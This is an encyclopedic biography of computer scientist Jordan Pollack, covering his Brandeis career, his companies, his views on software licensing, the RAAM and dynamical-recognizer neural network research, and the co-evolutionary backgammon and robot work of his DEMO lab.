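# Jordan Pollack: his career, his neural network research and the evolved robots of the DEMO lab

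## Career, posts and companies

Jordan B. Pollack is an American computer scientist, now professor emeritus at Brandeis University in Massachusetts. He began with neural networks that process language and moved on to simulated evolution, in which a computer improves a population of designs by testing them, keeping the better ones and varying those at random. In his best-known work, from 2000, he and Hod Lipson evolved crawling machines in software and then 3D-printed their bodies. He has argued for decades that nobody will write an intelligent program by hand, and that intelligence has to evolve.

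### Education and posts

Pollack took his bachelor's degree at the State University of New York at Binghamton and his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where David Waltz, a researcher in computer vision and language, supervised him. According to his Brandeis University profile, he held an IBM graduate fellowship from 1984 to 1986, received his PhD in 1987, taught at Ohio State University from 1988 to 1994 and then moved to Brandeis. His thesis was on neural network models of language, and he continued to work on that subject throughout his time at Ohio State.

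At Brandeis he founded the Dynamical and Evolutionary Machine Organization (DEMO), the laboratory he directed for the rest of his career. Its funders included the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He chaired the computer science department from 2010 to 2019.

The DEMO lab works in artificial life, the study of life by building software or hardware that behaves like living things. In 2017 the International Society for Artificial Life gave Pollack its lifetime achievement award. He received it at a conference in Lyon, where he and his doctoral student Nick Moran also won the best paper prize, according to BrandeisNOW's *Professor Jordan Pollack recognized for outstanding contributions to computer science* (2017). When the university's reporter asked for the highlight of his career, he named the two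 dozen doctoral students and postdocs he had mentored.

Pollack's profile names him as one of *MIT Technology Review*'s "TR 10" of January 2001, which was a list of ten technologies rather than people. Fried (2000), in *Plastic chips, brain machines*, reported the list for CNET. It included robot design, data mining, biometrics and flexible transistors, and Fried gave Pollack's work as an example of how to approach robot design. In the magazine's entry, *Robot Design*, which carried Pollack's name, Talbot (2001) argued that the cost of tailoring a robot to each new task kept robots on assembly lines. In *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2013), the magazine's editors called the annual choice "entirely subjective", with no nominations or judges, and distinguished it from their list of young innovators, which honours people.

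Pollack has retired, almost certainly in 2025, although the year is an inference. Brandeis University's *Retiring and Faculty Emeriti*, an undated page of a commencement program, lists both Pollack and the health economist Stuart Altman, who retired in 2025 according to the Heller School's *Nearly a half century of pioneering research and expert leadership at Heller* (2025). The honorary graduates in the same program, Shirley Ann Jackson and Jim Obergefell, were at the ceremony of 18 May 2025, according to *Graduate Commencement* (2025) in the student newspaper, The Justice. Brandeis University's *2026 Retiring Faculty* does not list Pollack. Older pages, including his own homepage, still describe him as a full professor running the lab.

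### The ideas behind the research

When Pollack was a student, most AI researchers practised what is now called symbolic AI. They built programs from hand-written rules and data structures such as lists and logical formulas. A symbolic program for English might contain the rule that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and use it to break a sentence into a tree of parts. Such programs easily handle clauses nested inside other clauses to any depth. But somebody has to write every rule, and language has many exceptions.

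Connectionism, the rival approach, models thought with networks of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, are learned. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from other units by the weights of their connections, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The network's knowledge is stored in the weights, not in rules that someone has written. A persistent criticism of these networks in the 1980s was that a fixed set of units has no obvious way to store a tree structure. Pollack tried to find one in his early work, above all with a network called RAAM.

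The standard way to train a network is backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in proportion to its share of the error. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, which the program compares with the correct answer to get an error $E$, usually half the sum of the squared differences. The program then works backwards from the output. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much $E$ would change if any one weight $w$ changed slightly, and moves that weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

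$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Units in the middle of the network have no correct answers to compare their outputs with, so the backward pass computes each unit's error from the errors of the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights that connect them. After thousands of examples the errors are usually small, though training can get stuck.

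Backpropagation needs a correct answer for every example and an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Neither condition holds for a robot's body, because nobody knows the right number of legs in advance and that number can change only in whole steps.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a population of candidates, a way to vary them at random, and a score, called fitness, that determines which ones to keep. The computer scores every candidate, replaces the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. In the robot project of 2000, the score was distance. The computer tested each generation to find which robots could crawl the farthest and then refined the designs, according to Electronic Design's *Computer Program Simulates Evolution In Robotic Population*. Pollack had already tried the method on Lego in 1997, with a program that included enough physics to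 work with virtual bricks and evolved more complicated structures by itself.

The weak point is the score, because someone has to invent it, and a fixed test stops producing improvement once the population can pass it.

Co-evolution scores candidates against each other instead of against a fixed test. If the candidates are programs that play backgammon, each one's fitness is how often it beats the rest, so no expert has to define good play, and the opposition gets harder as the players improve. But without a fixed test, a high score means only that a player beats its present opponents, and a population can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another. These dynamics became the lab's main subject. On his homepage, Pollack distinguished them from ordinary genetic algorithms, the most common kind of evolutionary algorithm, which he thought rested on a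 naive faith in competition.

In *Software, Property & Human Civilization*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, Pollack (2001) said that physical law fixes which designs are possible and evolution explores them, but "The Game determines what persists." In his lab's simulations, an early discovery that gave only a passing advantage often survived because later discoveries depended on it. He saw the same thing in the blind spot of the human eye, the QWERTY keyboard and Microsoft's old DOS file system. None is the best design available, but all are hard to remove because so much else depends on them.

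### Collaborators

Most of Pollack's main results are joint work, much of it with students and postdocs.

- David Waltz, at Illinois, built with him a model of sentence understanding, published in 1985, in which rival readings of an ambiguous sentence compete inside a network until one wins.
- John Kolen, at Ohio State, showed with him that the outcome of backpropagation can depend very sharply on the random weights a network starts from.
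- Alan Blair was his co-author on the backgammon player that learned by playing against altered copies of itself.
- Sevan Ficici worked with him on the theory of co-evolution, in particular on why it so often stalls.
- Pablo Funes, who received his doctorate at Brandeis in 2001, wrote the Lego program with him.
- Hod Lipson was his partner on GOLEM, the crawling robots of 2000.

Pollack, Lipson, Funes and Gregory Hornby, another member of the lab, surveyed the robot work in *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* (2003), published in *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science.

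### Thinmail, Abuzz and Nannon

Pollack also did commercial work while he was a professor. On his homepage, he offered to advise companies on strategy and on how to limit their expectations of AI.

In 1999 Pollack founded Thinmail in Waltham, Massachusetts, to sell a system he had written that stripped attachments from incoming e-mail, stored them on a web site and left a link in the message. In MIT Technology Review's *Inbox on a Diet* (2001), he called this "just more polite than sending huge attachments." He wrote the system out of annoyance after someone e-mailed him a seven-megabyte file in the late 1990s. A file that size took more than 15 minutes to download on a 56-kilobit modem, the common home connection of the time.

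Thinmail's more interesting use was on the Palm Pilots and cell phones of 2001, which had so little memory that they normally threw attachments away. Thinmail kept the file on the company's server, and the user sent instructions to a program there called an "e-mail bot". The bot could send the file to a nearby fax machine for printing, forward it to someone else, or convert a Word or HTML document to plain text and return the first 100 lines to the phone. The system handled more than 30 file types, and the company planned to add scanned documents and voice messages.

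Customers paid according to how much storage they used and for how long. Ten megabytes for one day cost five cents. The first customer signed up in September 2000, and by January 2001 there were just over 350 users. At those prices it was a very small business, and Pollack ran it in his spare time. His later biographies credit him with founding Thinmail but don't mention a sale or any other outcome. The idea is still used in services such as Gmail, which replaces a file that is too big to attach with a link to a stored copy.

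According to the biographies, The New York Times bought Abuzz, a start-up he advised. His other venture was Nannon, a 2004 board game that reduces backgammon to close to its simplest form. According to Board Game Directory's *Nannon*, the board has six positions instead of 24, each side has three pieces instead of 15, and each player rolls one die. Pieces cannot stack, but an unbroken group of two or three adjacent pieces cannot be hit. Pollack's own company and Endless Games both published the game. Pollack (2005), in *Nannon*, also offered it to other researchers as a model for comparing learning methods and finding out why machine learning had done surprisingly well at backgammon.

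He also wanted to change the rules under which professors start such ventures. Most universities let their staff keep the royalties on a book, however large, but claim the income from a patent or a program, which he thought drove innovation underground. He proposed giving academics all their rights back and having the university take a share, "like 9 percent", of everything they created on campus, including books and company options.

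### Software as property

Thinmail rented out disk space by the day. Renting out the programs themselves was another matter, and around 2000 Pollack campaigned against it.

Pollack (2001) begins his argument in *Should the right to own property be preserved?* by dividing any object into three separable parts: the content, the physical medium that carries it, and a licence, meaning the legal or social understanding of what the holder may do with it. Nobody had to think about the licence for a printed book, because possession of the paper settled it. The owner could lend the book, sell it, or tear it up and sell the pages. Software separated the three parts. The buyer of a program gets a right to use it on the publisher's terms, and typically may not lend it, resell it or split a suite into its component programs.

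Pollack thought this also upset the economics of monopoly. A company that makes all the tractors still has to compete with the good used tractors it sold in earlier years, but a software company can shut down the market for used copies. Its customers buy a permanent right of use, then have to surrender that right and pay for it again when they upgrade. If they don't upgrade, the old version soon stops working with everything else. Pollack expected publishers to stop selling software altogether, and music, films and books to follow. He described the online library that people were looking forward to, with everything on demand for perhaps $50 a month, as a "private jukebox".

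He predicted that "within a couple of decades" nobody would be able to buy a new book or record. Taken literally, that was wrong, since shops still sell both, including vinyl. But he was right about the direction of software and music, at a time when the public argument was about piracy on Napster. Adobe stopped selling permanent licences to new versions of its design programs in 2013, and most people who pay for recorded music now pay a streaming service by the month. He expected the same change for cars, but it mostly hasn't happened.

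As a remedy, he proposed licences that people could own. A publisher would issue a fixed number of permanent licences, each good for the latest version of the program, and holders could trade them on an open market. Someone who had finished with a program could recover part of its price, and publishers would again face competition from what they had already sold. In the *Slashdot interview with Jordan Pollack* (2000), he called such licences "a form of currency", provided that people could trade them securely and nobody could duplicate them.

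Readers of Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers, had submitted questions to Pollack beforehand, and one reader in Slashdot's *Ask Jordan Pollack About AI* challenged that proviso. The reader argued that gold and oil are scarce, but a program costs nothing to copy, and the program does the work, not the licence. Limiting licences would therefore not make software scarce. Even if it could, the reader added, software is a tool like a wrench, and nobody would want a world with only a hundred 14mm wrenches.

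Pollack's best answer is probably one he gave in the Edge talk the following year. Ownership of a house or of money in the bank is already only an entry in an institution's computer, and it works because each transfer removes the entry from one person and gives it to another. But the analogy is weak on the point the reader raised, because someone who copies a program has the program, while copying a deed does not produce a second house. Publishers who sell ordinary licences face the same difficulty, so it is not specific to his scheme. The complaint about wrenches is that a fixed supply of licences would keep out people whom the publisher could have served at no extra cost.

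## Neural networks for language and nested structure, 1985 to 1994

"The cat ate the cheese" can be extended to "the dog chased the cat that ate the cheese", which can itself go inside a longer sentence, so the tree of phrases has no maximum depth. A neural network has a fixed number of units, and people who applied networks to language in the 1980s repeatedly built parsers that could only handle sentences below a certain length because of this, as Pollack (1990) noted in *High Level Connectionist Models*, a report to the Office of Naval Research.

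In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a general objection to connectionism. Voegtlin and Dominey (2005) explain the objection in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", because thoughts are combinations of reusable parts. A network that has learned a pattern for one sentence may have none for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that thinking works on the structure of a thought, whatever its content, as when someone infers P from "P and Q". Computer programs do this with pointers, stored addresses that link one part of a structure to the next, and networks have no pointers. One could build pointers out of units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the symbolic program would then be the theory of thought and the network merely its hardware.

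### A parser in which readings compete

*Natural Language Processing Using Spreading Activation And Lateral Inhibition* (Pollack and Waltz, 1982) set out the approach that became their 1985 parser. One of the parser's example sentences was "John shot some bucks", in which "shot" can mean fired at or wasted, and "bucks" can mean deer or dollars. The network had a separate unit for each meaning. Meanings that make sense together, such as firing and deer, excited each other, while rival meanings of the same word inhibited each other. Activation spread repeatedly through these links until one consistent set of units was strongly active and the others had faded.

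Context supplied extra activation, so a passage about hunting initially favoured the deer reading, and one about gambling favoured the dollar reading. The same mechanism covered what Waltz and Pollack's 1984 paper *Phenomenologically Plausible Parsing* called semantic garden paths, where a reader first misinterprets a word and then recovers. In "the astronomer married the star", the word "astronomer" initially favours the celestial meaning of "star", which "married" then rules out.

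The parser did not learn, because its designers set the meanings and links by hand. An ordinary program assembled a new network for each input, which avoided the problem of fixed size. Pollack called this "resorting to hybrid modeling" in *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (1988).

### The neuring machine

In his 1987 thesis, Pollack showed that a fixed network can in principle do anything a computer can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A network can easily implement the rules, but an unlimited tape is harder to represent.

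Pollack stored the contents of each stack in the digits of a number. A stack of bits reading 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes the binary fraction 0.101, or 0.625 in decimal. To push another 1 onto the stack, a unit halves the number and adds 0.5, which gives 0.8125, or 0.1101 in binary. To pop the stack, the network reads the top bit, which is 1 if the number is at least 0.5, then doubles the number and subtracts that bit. Two such stacks, one for each side of the reading head, make a tape.

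In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack (1991) listed what he had needed for this "neuring machine": rational values, constants, precise thresholds and multiplicative connections. With a multiplicative connection, the output of one unit sets the strength of a connection between two others, so the current rule can switch on a push and switch off a pop.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag strengthened Pollack's result in the early 1990s. His machine used two kinds of unit and relied on multiplication. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that weighted sums are enough, with rational weights and a single kind of unit whose output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Both proofs require unlimited precision, but any noise in a physical unit limits the number of digits it can hold. Neither construction shows how a network might learn its weights.

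### RAAM

Pollack next wanted a network that would learn its own code for trees. Other researchers had designed such codes by hand. David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, for example, stored structures as sets of triples drawn from 25 symbols. Pollack thought that these codes took too much human labour and needed complicated machinery to read back, and that spurious triples began to appear in the memory after a small number had been stored.

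RAAM, short for recursive auto-associative memory, has two parts. The compressor takes two lists of $k$ numbers and turns them into one list of $k$ numbers. The reconstructor takes a list of $k$ numbers and turns it back into two. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists and $R$ is their code, then

$$R = g(W_1 x + W_2 y + b), \qquad x' = g(V_1 R + c_1), \quad y' = g(V_2 R + c_2)$$

where the matrices $W$ and $V$ hold the weights, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the network also learns, and $g(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. Because the code is exactly as long as each of the lists that went into it, the compressor can take it as input again. That is how a network of fixed size can deal with a tree of any depth.

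Take the tree ((A B)(C D)), in which each letter stands for a fixed pattern of $k$ bits.

1. The compressor takes A and B and produces a code, $R_1$.
2. It takes C and D and produces $R_2$.
3. It takes $R_1$ and $R_2$ and produces $R_3$, which is the code for the whole tree.
4. To unpack the tree, the reconstructor turns $R_3$ into two lists, which should be close to $R_1$ and $R_2$. Neither matches the pattern of a letter, so there is more to unpack.
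5. The reconstructor turns the approximate $R_1$ into two lists close to A and B, and the approximate $R_2$ into two lists close to C and D. These do match letters, so the unpacking stops.

For training, Pollack joined the two parts into one network with $2k$ inputs, $k$ units in the middle and $2k$ outputs, and used backpropagation to make the output equal the input. This tree supplies three training examples:

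| Input | Code in the middle | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | $R_1$ | A, B |
| C, D | $R_2$ | C, D |
| $R_1$, $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $R_1$, $R_2$ |

The last row is unusual because $R_1$ and $R_2$ depend on the network's current weights, so every time training changes the weights, it also changes that row's inputs and targets. Pollack had no proof that this process would converge. He argued that because the letters never change, the codes one level up should stabilize, then the codes above those, and so on, provided the weights change slowly enough.

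The reconstructor was also trained to unpack only one level at a time, and Pollack relied on repeating that step to unpack deeper structures. He therefore set two standards of accuracy. Each value in a reconstructed letter could be off by up to 0.2, because the right answer was always 0 or 1 and easy to recognise. Each value in a reconstructed code could be off by only 0.05, because the reconstructor would have to unpack that code in turn.

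### What RAAM learned

The main experiment used $k = 10$ and seven trees from a toy grammar. The leaves were word classes such as determiner, adjective and noun, so ((D N)(V (D (A N)))) stands for sentences like "the dog chased the black cat". The seven trees and the phrases inside them made up 15 different structures, and the network learned to pack and unpack all of them.

The network gave similar codes to phrases of the same type, although nothing in its training identified the types, and one of the ten numbers in each code separated sentences from everything else. The one apparent mistake was a noun phrase of the form "the cat on the mat", whose code looked like a sentence's. Pollack pointed out that this phrase never occurred inside a larger one in the training set, so nothing in the training required the network to code it differently from a sentence.

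He also trained RAAMs on sequences, including the letters of common words and the stack of subgoals for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a larger experiment, in which the trees had three branches at each node and stood for sentences such as "Pat thought John knew Mary loved John". Each tree's code had 16 numbers. Pollack then trained a small separate network to turn the code for "X loved Y" directly into the code for "Y loved X". Four names give 16 such pairs. He trained the network on 12, and it got the other four right.

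This bears on the part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge about processes that work on structure. The small network swapped lover and loved without unpacking the code and without any mechanism for finding X and Y. It was tested on only four cases, but others soon did more with the same idea. David Chalmers used RAAM codes to turn active sentences into passive ones. In *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, Lonnie Chrisman objected that such codes are learned without regard to the task they will later be used for. He made the task part of the training and demonstrated his version on translation.

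### Where RAAM failed

Pollack acknowledged that the main weakness was how few new trees a trained network could store. To find them all, he started with the bare letters, tried every pair, kept those that survived packing and unpacking, and repeated this with the enlarged collection. The network with ten-number codes could store only about 30 new trees. Voegtlin and Dominey counted 31, of which 12 were ungrammatical. Pollack therefore declared it settled that networks could represent compound structures, but left open the question of systematicity, meaning whether they could represent all the related structures too. He hoped that better training or a bigger network would settle it.

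RAAM proved hard to scale up, and Alan Blair, working in Pollack's group at Brandeis, described two of the difficulties in *Two Layer Digital RAAM*. Small errors accumulate with every level of unpacking, so deeper trees need more precise codes. Codes for different structures can also become so similar during training that the network can't distinguish them. Blair avoided both problems by restricting the codes to values of +1 and −1, adding an extra layer to each part of the network, and choosing the codes before training began. His network could store 37 parse trees, containing 307 subtrees in total, in codes of only 17 numbers. But it couldn't store any tree outside its training set, which was a serious limitation because generalization was the whole point of the reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

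Errors also came from the test for when to stop unpacking. If the test for a letter is too strict, the reconstructor goes on unpacking a letter, perhaps forever, and if it is too loose, the reconstructor stops at a code that still has contents.

Voegtlin and Dominey reran the original experiment and traced much of the trouble to backpropagation. Their copy of RAAM could store up to 122 trees if they stopped training after about 300 rounds. With further training, the network fitted its examples more closely, until it could store only the 15 structures it had been trained on. They then removed the squeezing function $g$ and replaced backpropagation with a simpler learning rule, which finds the directions in which the training data vary most. The same number of units could now store 1,989 trees. When trained on 14 sentences, the new version could store 15,988 trees, including one with 46 words,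 compared with 160 trees for the original method.

The linear version is also easier to understand, because its codes can be added and subtracted. The code for "on the black cat" equals the code for "on the cat", plus "chased the black cat", minus "chased the cat". Sums like this give the network codes for phrases that weren't in its training examples. Most of the new trees were still ungrammatical, though, so the network had learned to store trees in general rather than the grammar of its examples. Voegtlin and Dominey didn't count this as a failure, and the result still answers the complaint that networks cannot represent new structures at all.

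Pollack had meanwhile been wondering how much a RAAM could hold if precision were unlimited. If $k$ is 1, the compressor must turn two numbers into one. Interleaving their digits does this without losing information. For example, 0.13 and 0.42 become 0.1432, from which both originals can be recovered. But the graph of that function is jagged at every scale, and in the limit it is a fractal, a shape that endlessly contains smaller copies of itself. Pollack described this as opening "the door to chaos".

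### Dynamical recognizers

Pollack found fractals again when he turned from storing trees to recognising strings. The usual device for this task is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. An automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s needs just two states, odd and even, and changes state at every 1.

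In a dynamical recognizer, the state is a point in a continuous space. Each symbol $a$ has its own transformation $\omega_a$, which moves the point. From a fixed starting point $z_0$, the string $a_1 a_2 \ldots a_n$ leads to

$$z_n = \omega_{a_n}(\ldots \omega_{a_2}(\omega_{a_1}(z_0)))$$

and the recognizer accepts the string if $z_n$ falls on the right side of a threshold.

Pollack gave an example of a recognizer for balanced brackets, a task that no finite automaton can do for unlimited nesting. Its state is a single number that starts at 1. An opening bracket halves the number and a closing bracket doubles it, but a closing bracket with nothing to close changes it from 1 to 0, where it stays. The recognizer accepts a string if the final number is above 0.75. For "(())" the number goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1, so the recognizer accepts. It rejects "(()", which ends at 0.5, and "())(", which ends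 at 0. The recognizer can handle brackets nested to any depth, again assuming unlimited precision.

Pollack used a network that could learn such transformations from examples. It had multiplicative connections, so the current state sets the weights that process the next symbol. The training examples specify whether the network should accept a string, but not which states it should pass through. To get around this, he traced the error back just one step in time.

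His simplest test was to recognize strings with an odd number of 1s. He trained a network on 13 strings of up to five symbols and saved its weights after every pass through the set. Then he fed each saved version longer and longer strings of 1s, for which the correct answer alternates with each added 1. Up to pass 84 the network improved on the short strings, but on long ones its output settled to a single value, making odd and even indistinguishable. At pass 85 a very small change in the weights made the output alternate indefinitely, and further training quickly widened the gap between the alternating values. Pollack called this induction by phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, and compared it to sudden insight in people and to bursts of rapid change in evolution. The comparison is loose, but the transition is a definite mathematical event. Before it, the network could not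 have solved the problem for strings of every length, however well it scored on the examples.

Pollack then trained his network on seven small languages that Masaru Tomita had published in 1982 with example strings. They include strings of 1s only, strings without three 0s in a row, and strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. In ten runs per language, the network separated the examples every time for two of the languages, twice for strings that repeat the pair 10, and never for the multiple-of-three language, which it had earlier learned only after several restarts. It never found the simple rule that Tomita had in mind for a language. Even the network trained on strings of 1s accepted a string containing a 0 if enough 1s came after it.

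Pollack was more interested in what the networks had learned. He expected their states to form a few clumps, one for each state of some finite automaton, and for some of the languages they did. For three of the languages, the states formed intricate patterns instead. When he divided the space into small cubes and counted the occupied ones, the count for one network kept growing as the cubes shrank, and the set had a fractal dimension of about 1.4. He recognised the mechanism from computer graphics, where a program draws a realistic fern by repeatedly applying a few simple transformations in random order, much as a recognizer transforms its state when it reads every possible string.

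From this he drew a hypothesis about grammar. Linguists rank languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, context-free languages such as nested brackets also need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a more powerful machine. Pollack proposed that a recognizer's language is regular if the threshold passes between separate clumps of states, context-free if it cuts through a self-similar fractal, and context-sensitive if it cuts through a chaotic region. If he was right, a brain could have something like a recursive grammar without containing any rules.

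Pollack admitted that the hypothesis implied six theorems and that he had proved none of them. The pictures are also not enough to establish the conclusion, because a network can pass through infinitely many different states and still recognise a regular language, if the differences never affect which strings it accepts. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), Blair and Pollack examined when a trained network's language is beyond what a finite automaton can recognise. They suggested that a small network may sometimes fit its examples more easily with such a language.

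### Complexity and the observer

The number of states Pollack counted in his network depended on the size of the cubes he used to count them. John Kolen and Pollack generalized this point in "The Observers' Paradox" (1995), where they argued that the computational complexity people find in a physical system depends partly on how they measure it.

A point travels round a circle at a steady speed on each lap, but its speed changes from one lap to the next. One observer divides the circle into halves and records at regular intervals whether the point is in the right half (R) or the left half (L). Each lap gives some number of Rs followed by the same number of Ls, a pattern that needs a context-free grammar. Another observer watches the same motion but divides the circle into thirds, so each lap gives three runs of equal length. No context-free grammar can describe that pattern, which needs a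 context-sensitive one.

The argument targeted a familiar inference in linguistics, that the grammar needed to describe sentences shows what kind of machine must be in the speaker's head. The example of the rotating point shows that this conclusion doesn't follow automatically. But the example seems less damaging for language than for physics, because speakers and listeners use words themselves, so the division of speech into words isn't imposed by an outside observer. Whatever is in their heads has to produce and recognise those same words.

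### Later networks

Jeffrey Elman worked on nested sentences at the same time, using a different method that needs no trees in its training data. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of sentences with relative clauses inside relative clauses. Steedman (1999), in *Connectionist Sentence Processing in Perspective*, thought that networks like Elman's were closer to programs that label words with parts of speech than to parsers, and that memories like Pollack's might be more useful for learning grammar.

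RAAM's design returned around 2011 as the recursive autoencoder, trained on much larger data sets. In *Semantic Compositionality through Recursive Matrix-Vector Spaces* (2012), Socher, Huval and colleagues gave every node of a parse tree a vector for its meaning and a matrix for how it changes its neighbour's meaning, as "very" does in "very good". These networks mostly had to judge or classify a sentence, which is much easier than reconstructing the whole tree from its code.

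Today's language models descend from Elman's task more than from RAAM, since they too learn by predicting the next word. Most are transformers, which keep a separate list of numbers for each word or piece of a word instead of compressing a sentence into one list. A transformer uses all the earlier lists when it computes a new one, so its working memory grows with the text. Such models handle nested clauses well in ordinary use, and some can analyse them explicitly. In "Large Linguistic Models" (2025), Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes asked several models to draw syntactic trees, and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did far better than the others.

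## Games and robots evolved at the DEMO lab

The DEMO lab aimed to build complex machines from simple components "with minimal human design effort". Games and simulated robots suited that aim because a program can score them automatically.

### Backgammon by trial and error

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. The network estimated the chance of winning from each position. After each move, temporal difference learning shifted that estimate towards the estimate for the next position, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. A later version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. Earlier programs that learned by self-play had mostly developed odd, brittle strategies, so it wasn't obvious why this one worked.

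In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much the learning method mattered by replacing it with about the crudest one available. Their network had 197 inputs describing the board, 20 units in the middle, one output and 3,980 weights. It scored the position that each legal move would lead to and chose the move with the highest score. Every weight started at zero. In each generation, the program copied the current champion, added a little random noise to each of the copy's weights, and played the copy against the champion.

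In the first version, a copy that won more than half the games became the new champion. The players improved quickly and then sank into mediocrity, because backgammon involves so much luck that a weak challenger often won a short match. Pollack and Blair named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who was briefly world heavyweight champion in 1990. They made two changes. The games came in pairs with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so two identical players would always win one each. And a successful challenger no longer replaced the champion, but only shifted its weights slightly:

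$$w_{\text{champion}} \leftarrow 0.95\,w_{\text{champion}} + 0.05\,w_{\text{challenger}}$$

The challenger is the champion plus noise, so this adds a twentieth of the noise to the champion. One lucky match could therefore do little damage.

A challenger had to win three games out of four at first, five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. At the start, the champion won no games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games. The best player from any run reached about 45%.

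The method was also sensitive to timing. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times on the same schedule, only one player was competitive. In the other runs, the matches had become harder to win too early, so almost no challenger succeeded and learning slowed. They then had the program make matches harder only when challengers were winning more than 15% of them, and all ten players became competitive.

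### What TD-Gammon owed to backgammon

Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal difference learning had given TD-Gammon some advantage but "was not essential for its success". They attributed that success to self-play and the game itself.

Their best evidence for self-play came from an experiment with fixed opponents. The network learned quickly against a weak opponent, then slowed down as it began to win most games. It learned very slowly at first against a strong opponent because it hardly ever won. A network that played against itself did better than any trained against a fixed opponent, since its opponent was always about as good as it was.

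They measured how long the game's outcome stays in doubt. They had their final champion play itself, took positions from different stages of its games and played out each one 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so there was something to learn from every move. The dice also kept the games from repeating. In Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead tends to grow.

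Tesauro replied in the same issue of *Machine Learning* with *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (Tesauro, 1998). He had never tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, so Pollack and Blair had used indirect evidence to judge them about as good as their own. In the reply, he reported that his network with 20 middle units, nearly identical in design to Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the gap between the two networks at 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

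He also offered an explanation for the gap. Pubeval scores a position with a weighted sum, and a network with a middle layer should be able to beat it by learning how features of the board interact. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, he reached 41%, and the weights were still very small when improvement stopped. With small weights, the units respond almost linearly, so the network behaves like another weighted sum.

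Tesauro was right about the comparison, and his point undermines the claim that the two methods reached similar skill. But he also called it surprising that such a crude method, which made random changes to thousands of weights and used no population, worked at all. Even a very weak learning method can evidently improve a great deal through self-play at backgammon, and Pollack and Blair's advice to test any successful method against the weakest possible alternative still seems sound. Their argument that backgammon is specially suited to self-play has held up less well. They thought that adding randomness to other games would not be enough to make self-play work. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by self-play, with some randomness in its choice of moves, although it used a far stronger learning method and searched ahead.

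### Mediocre stable states

Self-play more often stalls. Pollack and Blair described learning as a second game between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, who wants to avoid correction. In self-play, each player is the other's teacher, and both can do well in this second game by not challenging each other.

Two programs may learn a single line of play at tic-tac-toe that always ends in a draw. They never encounter any other position, so they never learn how to play one. A mutant that departs from that line will probably blunder and lose, and selection removes it. Two perfect players would also draw every game, so the scores don't show that a child could beat either program by opening differently.

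Pollack and Blair called this a mediocre stable state. In game theory it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Two players can reach it by drawing, or by taking turns to throw games so that each wins half. Pollack and Blair saw the same thing in schools, where a student who gets all the answers right rewards the teacher with a good evaluation for not asking harder questions.

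In "Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning" (1998), Sevan Ficici and Pollack looked for a game in which players could not get high scores by keeping the task easy. One population produced strings of 0s and 1s, and two others, one friendly and one hostile, tried to predict them. A producer scored when a friendly predictor guessed right and when a hostile one guessed wrong. With only the friendly predictor, a producer could write 0 forever and both would get perfect scores. The hostile predictor ruled that out, and the friendly one ruled out strings that nobody could predict.

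Another approach was to use people as opponents. In 1997, Pablo Funes, Elizabeth Sklar, Hugues Juillé and Pollack put a version of the video game Tron on the Internet, where visitors played against evolving programs. The programs' fitness scores came from these games, and the human players had no reason to collude with them.

### Sorting networks and cellular automata

Juillé, one of Pollack's doctoral students, took on problems where other people had already set records, including the search for smaller sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Four numbers need five comparators. For 13 numbers, the best human design had 46, and in 1995 Juillé's evolutionary search found one with 45. This was still the best known when Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011)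 worked on the same problem in *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks*. Pollack was not a co-author of Juillé's result, and the search didn't use co-evolution.

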